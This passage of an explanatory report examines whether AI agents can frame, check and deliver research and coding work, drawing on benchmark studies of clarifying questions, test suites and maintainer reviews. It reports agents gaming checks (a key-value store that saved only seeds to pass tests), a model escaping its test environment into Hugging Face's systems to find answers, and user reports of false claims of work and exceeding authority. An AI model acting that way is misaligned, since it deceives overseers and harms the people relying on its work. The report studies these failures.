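The people who framed the task also decided which side effects were tolerable. Each method had to pass a check that it hadn't made the small model less capable, but the check allowed drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. On a test of following instructions, the best method lowered the score for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together probably aren't. A company that cared about following instructions might reject some of these methods, but the agents had no reason to avoid these drops because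 the task didn't require it.

Agents can also fall short when the score is fixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents knew what they had to improve but achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from a training technique that people had recently invented. Together with the lack of invention in the experiment-design tasks, this suggests that agents do best when the measure is fixed and combining known methods well is enough.

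### Framing, checking or long tasks

The shadow evaluations therefore don't show why the agents failed. The agents may have framed the research badly or been unable to tell good work from bad, or agents may do worse on any project that lasts for days.

The evidence against the last explanation is fairly good. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed up to 120 hours, the same as the original deadline in the shadow evaluations. 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving in the last quarter of their processor time. In an earlier experiment by some of the shadow evaluations team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. But the forgotten page limits and unspent budgets do look like problems with long projects. The agents that fixed bad behaviours may have avoided these problems because each new attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of notes about earlier attempts.

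It is harder to judge how well the agents can check research. Their AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts. Nguyen's main objection to the detector paper was that its conclusion went far beyond its experiments, and the agent's final review of its own paper made nearly the same point, so the agent had the criticism it needed. But the AI reviewers mixed serious flaws with trivial ones, and they mostly rated the papers weak rejects when the experts thought them much worse. Both papers were bad, so we also can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

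Checking also went wrong in other studies, including the misread pilot at Epoch. In the experiment-design tasks, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could not reliably distinguish real improvements from random variation.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity or judgement, while others think the agents got stuck on an early belief.

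A larger experiment could separate the three explanations. Suppose researchers collected 20 unpublished papers and ran an agent on each question eight times, once for every combination of three kinds of help:

- For help with framing, the paper's authors would write a page on which data, comparisons and size of effect would persuade them, without revealing their method or findings.
- For help with checking, an expert would look at the work once a day and name its most serious flaw, but suggest no remedy.
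- For help with length, software would divide the project into one-day stages. Each stage would begin with a fresh agent, the full instructions and notes from the day before, and the software wouldn't let the project end while useful time and money remained.

Outside experts would then grade the agents' papers, mixed with some human ones, without knowing which help each agent had received. If framing was the main problem, the authors' page should help most, even without the expert's visits. If agents mainly fail on long projects, the daily stages should help most, and agents without those stages should also do badly on equally long projects with a fixed score.

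Framing and checking might also depend on each other. An agent may gain little from a clear standard if it can't tell whether its work meets the standard, or from criticism if it doesn't know what it is aiming for. Let $a_0$ be the acceptance rate with neither kind of help, $a_F$ and $a_C$ the rates with framing or checking help alone, and $a_{FC}$ the rate with both. The extra benefit of combining them is

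$$(a_{FC} - a_F) - (a_C - a_0)$$

If 5 percent of papers succeeded without help, 10 percent with either kind alone and 50 percent with both, the gain from both together would be 35 percentage points more than the sum of the separate gains. It would then make little sense to ask which of the two was the bottleneck.

The experiment would need 160 runs, with each kind of help given in 80 and withheld in the other 80. At an acceptance rate of around 30 percent, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The AI models would cost $480,000, at $3,000 a run, not including processors or experts. That is a lot for one study, though not for a company that plans to automate its research.

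One difficulty is that an expert who points out a flaw, such as data that are too narrow, also reveals something about the standard and so does a little of the framing. Some runs could therefore receive only a verdict, such as "not good enough yet". If a bare verdict helped as much as a named flaw, the agents' main weakness would be in recognising bad work. The shadow evaluations weakly suggest that it isn't, since reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

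None of this would test whether AI can choose a problem. In every study here, people supplied the question or at least the task, so none of them reaches F-2. The nearest evidence is mixed. Epoch's models suggested promising directions, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful. In a proper test, agents and researchers would propose problems in the same broad field, and research teams would work on a random selection of the proposals without knowing who had written them. If the teams picked their favourites, they would be doing part of the choosing. It might take a year or more to see which problems had been worth the effort, and by then the agents would be several generations old.

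## Whether AI agents notice that a request is incomplete

People who delegate work to an agent often know roughly what they want but leave something out of the request. Few want the agent to choose a research problem, so the framing left to it is mostly noticing what is missing and then asking, looking for the answer or guessing. For the clinic's one-sentence request, the agent has to settle whether the manager is worried about idle doctors or untreated patients before it writes much code.

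### When a question is worth asking

An agent shouldn't ask about everything, because each question interrupts somebody. Let $p$ be the probability that its best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of interrupting. If the person can answer correctly, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose again that nine out of ten clinics worry about idle doctors, so guessing that this one does is wrong 10 percent of the time. A wrong guess wastes two hours of the manager's time, because she checks a program she can't use and then has to check its replacement. Guessing therefore loses her 12 minutes on average. If a reply takes her six minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing, the agent should ask. With these times, it should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5 percent. But it should pick a colour for the reminder's heading without asking,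 even if she would dislike half of its choices, because changing the colour takes a minute.

The agent might also find the answer in the clinic's records. Looking costs something and may fail, and each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures:

$$q(k) = \frac{\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-\rho+\rho(1-\alpha)^k}$$

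$\rho$ is the probability that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. If a search costs as much as one minute of the manager's time, it is worth running only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of saving her the six-minute reply. The agent should therefore search up to twice and ask her if both searches fail.

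The answer to a clarifying question is most useful before the agent builds on its guess, and has very little use once the manager has checked the program. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that existing methods for deciding when to ask mostly treat information as equally useful at any stage.

All of this depends on the agent having a sensible estimate of $p$. If it is certain of a wrong guess, it will not ask. But it might also carry on with a guess it rates as uncertain, because its training or instructions discourage stopping. A user who sees only that the agent didn't ask can't tell which failure occurred.

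### What missing information costs

Several groups have removed information from tasks to measure how much its absence hurts agents' performance. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two details from each request, and ran agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks.

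| Test and model | Full information | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | near 0% | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | near 0% | 9% |

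The drop from the first column to the second is weak evidence about agents, because the researchers chose details that matter. Trinh and colleagues even discarded tasks that models could often pass without asking. The last column is more informative, showing that asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss in the first three rows, but much less in the last two, where many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the written request for a database task but no access to the database, its questions covered 11 percent of the hidden information, compared with 61 percent with access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss a lot.

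GPT-6 Astra had the best result in Li and colleagues' test, at 67 percent. But they told every agent to clarify the important details, so the test measures how well agents ask, not whether they would have thought to ask. They also found that, on average, 69 percent of the requirements missing from a real Upwork client's first message came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may not have thought of some of the others until they had something to look at.

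Agents cope especially badly when the request omits a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions). It used 48 tasks, each with six incomplete versions, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full information, agents finished the task and kept to its restrictions in 76.5 percent of runs. When the request omitted the goal, that fell to 12.5 percent. When it omitted the restrictions, the rate fell to zero. Agents still finished 77.5 percent of those tasks, but each time they broke an unstated rule, such as a ban on opening protected files.

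Agents failed if they broke a rule they had not been given. This is arguably fair, because a careful employee might check before opening a file of passwords even without being told to. The agents rarely checked. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by assuming that each agent that asked would then have done as well as it did with full information. Success would have risen to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2 percent when the restrictions were missing, which implies that agents asked in only about 4 percent of those runs. An agent has less reason to notice a missing restriction because, unlike a missing goal, it removes an obstacle instead of stopping the work.

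### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. *SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who does this, modelled on terse, fussy developers in records of real coding sessions. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements over about seven messages. On 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 50.7 percent of the time when it got all the requirements at once, and 26.7 percent when it got them gradually. GPT 5.5's success rate fell from 48.0 to 24.7 percent.

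Unnoticed gaps explain only part of this. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements that the user had stated but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14 percent. Another 12 percent were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. So an agent that asked about every gap would still fail many of these tasks unless it also kept track of the answers.

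### Unable to see the gap, or disinclined to stop

The clearest evidence on why agents don't speak up comes from outdated requests. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Across five models, they made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. These requests contained a false assumption rather than an omission, but in both cases the agent has to notice that the request doesn't fit the situation.

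Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it has gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

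The last two rows show that Sonnet left the code alone 15 percentage points more often when the instructions allowed for doing nothing. But it realised that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions, in 79.5 and 81 percent of cases, according to a model that labelled the records of its work. The gap came from cases in which Sonnet could see the problem but lacked permission to stop. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

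A further experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues found contrary evidence. It used 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug, so the code still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3 percent when the instructions allowed it to make no changes. It left code that really was fixed alone at almost the same rates. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that the instructions made Sonnet more willing to leave code alone in general, without making it better at telling when it should.

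Other results also suggest that instructions and software have a large effect on how often agents ask questions. In one of Pu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when it was told in a note that the user was waiting to answer. It asked 124 when it was told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The notes changed $c$ in the rule, and Sonnet responded sensibly. But it also gained less from questions when it asked fewer, as they improved its average score by 25.6 points with the first note and 16.7 with the second. In the tests by Huang, Li and colleagues, agents in one harness asked in 26.6 percent of incomplete tasks, while the same models in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent.

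Trinh and colleagues found that OpenAI's models failed mostly by acting on false beliefs. Giving them a tool for asking questions barely changed this, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything to ask about. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often stated in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

Training can help with both. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about hidden information and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those terms alone, a question pays when its chance of being relevant is above

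$$\frac{0.1}{0.3+0.1} = 25\%$$

A further reward for covering more of the gaps encourages the model to ask even more questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be ambiguous. The test sets were small, with 30 tasks in each field.

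Agents seem able to detect many gaps that they don't act on, and better instructions would quickly fix a good part of that problem. Instructions don't fix cases where an agent confidently believes something false and its reasoning never identifies the belief as a guess. Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, and the best result for a recent model comes from a test in which the model was told to ask.

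A more direct test would stop agents halfway through a task, copy each session, and ask the copy to list what it had assumed and how sure it was. If the list included the missing requirement and the original agent never asked about it, the agent had noticed the gap and carried on. If the list didn't include it, the agent probably couldn't tell it was missing. Li and colleagues already use separate copies to test what agents have understood, so that the questions can't give the working agent hints.

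### How people brief an agent

People who use agents a lot expect this behaviour. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write two briefs for a long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI system. They explained the aim and the reasons for it to the colleague and left the approach open, but gave the AI system steps, approved sources and rules about when to stop and report. One participant, who expected an AI system to "just steamroll right ahead", told it to report every day and to get in touch whenever it was unsure.

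The participants didn't particularly want to write like this. They wanted an AI that would question an unclear request before starting, as a good colleague would, but still be fast and able to read everything. Nobody ran the briefs, so the study can't show whether the tracks produce better work. The tracks take longer to write, and they might make the work worse. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, a plain command to edit the code led to more needless edits than the bug report alone.

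Telling an agent the reason for an order may help more than giving it another rule. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent that doesn't know an order's purpose can't tell which departures from the order would serve that purpose. If a manager adds that diabetic patients who miss check-ups end up in hospital, the agent can work out that overbooking won't help. Lumbroso's only evidence is a few of his own projects, with nothing to compare them to.

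### What users complain about

How much agents should ask depends on how much people mind being asked. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user hadn't expected. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups. The groups don't correspond exactly to intent, execution and reporting, but a rough division is possible:

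- About 42 percent concern intent. In 26.8 percent the agent ignored instructions or departed from the plan, and in 15.7 percent it misjudged how much authority it had.
- Another 29.0 percent concern execution, such as running for hours without progress, wasting money or stopping early.
- False reporting accounts for 17.3 percent, for example when an agent claimed to have updated a file that it hadn't touched.
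- The remaining 11 percent or so cover overconfidence and flattery, leaked information and gaming a measure of success.

Only 4.2 percent of the reports describe an agent taking a consequential step without permission, and 1.2 percent describe one asking when it didn't need to. Many more, 13.0 percent, describe an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. However, these percentages cover only failures that people noticed and complained about. When Mittal and colleagues showed examples to 73 experienced users, the number who had encountered each failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

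The same users rated needless questions among the mildest failures, at 1.9 on a five-point severity scale. They considered acting without permission both serious and hard to notice. For them, $L$ is large compared with $c$, so most would probably be happy for agents to ask more.

### Many agents and one manager

That may change when one person runs ten agents at once, because each question then delays the answers to the others. In Wang and colleagues' model of this situation, each agent can search for its missing information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work can often ask earlier, since the reply may arrive before the agent needs it.

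They prove that no method of ranking the questions one agent at a time always gives the best order. Suppose, for example, that the manager can answer one question an hour. An urgent agent has two hours of other work left, and each hour's delay to its task carries a penalty of 3. A minor agent has no other work left, and each hour's delay carries a penalty of 1. She should answer the minor agent first, because the urgent agent can wait until the second hour without delaying its task. Now suppose there is a second, identical urgent agent. If she still answers the minor agent first, one urgent task finishes an hour late, for a penalty of 3. If she answers the minor agent last, its task finishes two hours late, for a penalty of 2. So she should now answer the minor agent last, although nothing about its task has changed.

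Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. But their model doesn't let agents guess, as real agents can. As the queue grows, asking causes more delay, which raises $c$. Under the rule $pL > c$, each agent then guesses more often, just when the manager has the least time to catch a wrong guess.

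## Whether passing the tests means the work is acceptable

A manager who doesn't have time to check every guess could have software do the checking. Programmers have done this for decades, and few fields have automatic checks as good as theirs. Programming is therefore a good field for studying how much of the decision to accept work can be left to automatic checks.

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the main program and compare what it does with what it should do. One test might set the clock to 8:05 p.m. and fail if the clinic's program sends a reminder. Someone who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a page that shows the proposed change line by line. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, can ask for revisions, reject the change or merge it into the official version. Merging is a form of acceptance, because the maintainers will have to deal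 with whatever the change breaks.

Benchmarks for coding agents usually score work only by whether it passes tests. The best known, SWE-bench, uses problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. An agent receives the report and the old code but can't see the tests. Its change must pass the tests that the old code failed and still pass the ones that the old code passed, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

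### What maintainers would merge

In a study from March, METR (2026) had maintainers judge the same kind of work. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written each one. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Maintainers' judgements are partly subjective, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect score:

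$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of changes merged}}{0.68}$$

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it. These gaps imply that agents passed the tests in about 58 percent of attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Even allowing for noise, maintainers would reject more than two-fifths of the changes that passed, a share METR describes as roughly half.

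The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code, so the tests had missed plain errors. Others worked but were badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the projects or the reviewers.

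Some features of the study favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. It also removed leftover debugging files. On the other hand, the reviewers couldn't run their usual automatic tools. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, because in a small check of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

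METR's main caveat is that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't meet maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But revisions take up maintainers' time. If maintainers accept each version of a change with probability $p$, they need $1/p$ reviews on average for every change they merge. Without the adjustment, $p$ is about 0.39 for AI-written changes that pass the tests and 0.68 for the human-written ones, which means about 2.5 reviews for an agent's change and 1.5 for a person's. Feedback should improve later versions, so the real numbers are probably lower. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human changes had already passed one review.

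METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about eight minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Merge rates seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

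In real projects, reviewers often know that an AI wrote a change, and this seems to make them warier. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers about changes that had passed all the automatic checks. For changes that only added tests, 79.5 percent would probably accept a person's work without asking for an explanation, compared with 61.5 percent for an AI's. The drop was largest for rewrites meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. METR's maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, so this wariness can't explain the gap METR found, but it could widen the gap in practice.

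### Tests of newer models

All five models METR tested are now out of date. The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks for it, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a change with any of these faults scores zero. Other changes are scored on further criteria, such as readability.

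Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. According to Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier*, the later Claude Fable 5 scored about 30 percent on the hardest tasks, compared with about 10 percent for the previous Opus model. Programs and language models apply the maintainers' criteria, so these figures aren't merge rates, and the tasks are different from METR's. But the improvement suggests that agents are getting better at satisfying maintainers as well as tests.

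One FrontierCode task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text as if the function had printed every line. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of those warnings will be saved. No test of the program's current output could catch this, because the fault doesn't affect the output until the function is changed.

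Agents can also write their own tests, but these don't always show whether a fix works. FrontierCode checks an agent's tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to improve the performance of real programs. The agents changed tests in more than a third of these fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. Most of the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

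### Unclear requests and unfair tests

People who build coding benchmarks have had trouble both framing problems and verifying results. In 2024, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI. They flagged 38.3 percent for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks for these or other defects. At least 31 percent of the tasks must have had both unclear descriptions and flawed tests, because the first two figures add up to 99.4 percent, which is 31.1 points more than the share discarded.

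One discarded task had both defects. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test required the program to display a specific warning, word for word, but the project's developers had settled on that wording in a later discussion that the agent couldn't see.

The 68.3 percent is probably too high, as OpenAI acknowledges. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious fault. If each developer wrongly flagged one good task in ten, and their mistakes were independent, this rule would discard

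$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of the good tasks.

The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of them had problems. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found flaws in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed. Many tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

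OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the same project.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and repaired the software that reads the test results. They found 345 faulty changes that SWE-bench had counted as successes. In one task, a function had to handle gaps in two lists of data. The original test covered only the case where both lists had gaps, so one agent's solution passed even though it crashed when only one list had them.

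Tests can reject good changes and pass bad ones, and these errors can cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose 50 of 100 changes are good, and the tests reject ten of the good ones and pass ten of the bad ones. The pass rate is 50 percent, which matches the true share of good changes, even though the tests misjudged 20 of the 100 changes. A benchmark like this might still be useful for tracking progress, but a maintainer who merged every change that passed would merge ten bad ones.

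OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If both figures are right, the best model passed the tests on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lenient tests, or guessed or remembered requirements that the task descriptions left out.

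OpenAI says such flaws are now easier to find because models can inspect descriptions, tests and failed attempts in detail. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken. Human engineers reviewed the same 286 and identified 249. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers selected as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 percent. Lenient tests may be harder to spot because a reviewer has to think of a case the test leaves out.

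### The database that stored nothing

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The clinic could use one to look up a patient's phone number by patient number. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such stores from scratch. They chose this kind of program partly because it is easy to check, since reading a key should always return the last value saved under it.

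After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. This surprised a human reviewer, who read the code. The benchmark calculated each test value from its key and a small starting number called a seed. The agent had worked this out, so its program saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. Every answer was correct, so the store passed its tests, but it had stopped storing the data. It would have been useless to the clinic, because nobody can calculate a patient's phone number from a seed.

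The trick saved a lot of memory. One of the project's example specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory limit of 8 GB. The seeds for that many values would take up only 4 GB.

In another run, the keys in the test data happened to be closely packed whole numbers. The agent used each number directly as a storage position and skipped the usual step of scrambling the keys to spread them out. If the keys had been names, the store would have put different items in the same place and returned wrong data without warning. Whether the shortcut is a cheat depends on how people frame the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that it is a legitimate optimisation if the real keys will also be closely packed numbers, and that people should then add that fact to the specification.

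Sometimes the agent takes the specification literally. When Liu and colleagues allowed a store 8 GB of memory, the agent's first working version used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of starting work. They had assumed any sensible program would leave some memory free. After they added a line about this to the specification, the same agent left about 15 percent free.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

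Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the key-value stores, uses the sixfold speed-up to explain two ways in which tests can mislead. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper he co-wrote, set them out formally. An evaluator $E$, such as a test suite, checks a program $P$ against written requirements $R$, under assumptions $M$ about the conditions in which the program will run:

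$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

The requirement gap is the difference between $R$ and what people actually want. The model gap is the difference between $M$ and the real world ("model" here means a description of working conditions, not an AI model). The store had both gaps. Nobody had written down that it must keep whatever data users give it, and the test data were predictable in a way that real data aren't. Less predictable test data would have exposed the trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

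The evaluator can also fail to enforce requirements that somebody did write down, as happened with the gaps in two lists. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. The clinic's program could suffer from all three:

| Gap | What goes wrong at the clinic | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The program sends texts after eight in the evening when the clocks change, and no test covers that night | More tests, or a proof |
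| Requirement gap | The count of missed appointments falls because the program relabels absent patients | Someone who knows what the clinic wants |
| Model gap | The tests assume that every reminder arrives, but a fifth of the phone numbers are out of date | Use with real patients |

A proof checker can close the evaluation gap but not the other two. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and relies on human approval for the requirement gap and evidence from the running program for the model gap. The model gap also occurs outside software. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, points out that testing a medical device only on trained nurses isn't adequate if the device is meant for patients.

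Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. They allow exceptions for narrow problems. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so an engineer can check them all, although doing so doesn't measure how much power the circuit uses.

But the clinic can accept a program without certainty, as long as it knows how often the gaps cause serious trouble and how much effort it takes to find them. Krentsel and colleagues expect better agents to handle common omissions on their own. The rest would be rare or specific to one organisation, so each might take more effort to find. They recommend measuring whether this prediction holds. They also argue that agents lack the authority to decide what people want, which is a reason for people to keep part of the decision however capable agents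 become.

In the meantime, they recommend releasing programs gradually. The clinic could start with one doctor who sees ten of its 100 daily patients, so a bad program would affect only a tenth as many people. The clinic would quickly find patients marked as cancelled who had never called. But if a small improvement in attendance takes three months to measure across the whole clinic, measuring it as precisely with one doctor would take about 30 months. Gradual release is better for catching failures that show up in single cases than for finding out whether the program works.

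### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

An agent rewarded for speed resembles the teachers in the economists Holmström and Milgrom's example, who spend less time on creative problem-solving when schools pay them by test scores. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a programmer puts effort $m$ into making a store fast, which her employer measures, and effort $u$ into making it reliable, which he doesn't. She cares about both, gaining satisfaction $b$ from each unit of effort, and earns a bonus $w$ for each unit of $m$. Her effort costs her

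$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + u^2) + k\,m\,u$$

where $k$, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much working on one part makes the other more tiring. As long as the result isn't negative, her best choice of $u$ is

$$u = \frac{b}{1+k} - \frac{k\,w}{1-k^2}$$

With $b = 3$ and $k = 0.5$, she puts two units of effort into each part without a bonus. A bonus of 1 raises her effort on speed to 3.3 units and cuts her effort on reliability to 1.3. With a bonus of 3, she puts six units into speed and none into reliability. If $k$ were zero, the two parts wouldn't compete for her effort, and the bonus wouldn't reduce her effort on reliability.

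An AI agent doesn't get tired, but the two parts can still compete if the design with the best score isn't the one the client wants. Storing the data took memory, which made the store slower. In another of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, an optimiser had to spread work evenly among the components of an AI system, and improved its score by giving some of them no work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model went much further in a cybersecurity test, breaking out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

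Pursuing test scores doesn't always make the rest of the work worse. SWE-bench doesn't measure code quality, yet METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. Companies can reward quality in other ways during training, but the scores don't show whether they have. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers found its code substantially worse.

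For teachers, a fixed salary may solve the problem. The equivalent for an agent might be asking it to make the store twice as fast instead of as fast as possible, so that it can stop once it has found an honest improvement. The other approach is to measure more. Liu and colleagues recommend using test values that the agent can't predict, and restarting the store to see whether the data survive. They thought of these checks after the trick had been found by a person who looked at the code because a sixfold improvement was surprising. A trick that made the store only 20 percent faster might have gone unnoticed.

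## Whether AI can check the work of AI

A person read the code behind a surprising result and found that the database had saved only seeds. If another AI model could catch such mistakes just as well, people could delegate verification along with execution.

A clinic that wants AI to check its program has three options. It can ask the agent that wrote the program to check its own work. It can show the program and its monthly report to a separate model and ask for objections. Or it can give a reviewer access to the booking system so it can run the program and count how many patients arrived before and after. The report looks fine, so the reviewer that counts arrivals is most likely to notice the relabelled absences.

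### Agents that check themselves

An agent knows more about its own work than any other reviewer does, and checking it takes very little extra work. Self-checking is sometimes enough. In one experiment, 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks writing studies, posting them to a shared server and reviewing one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

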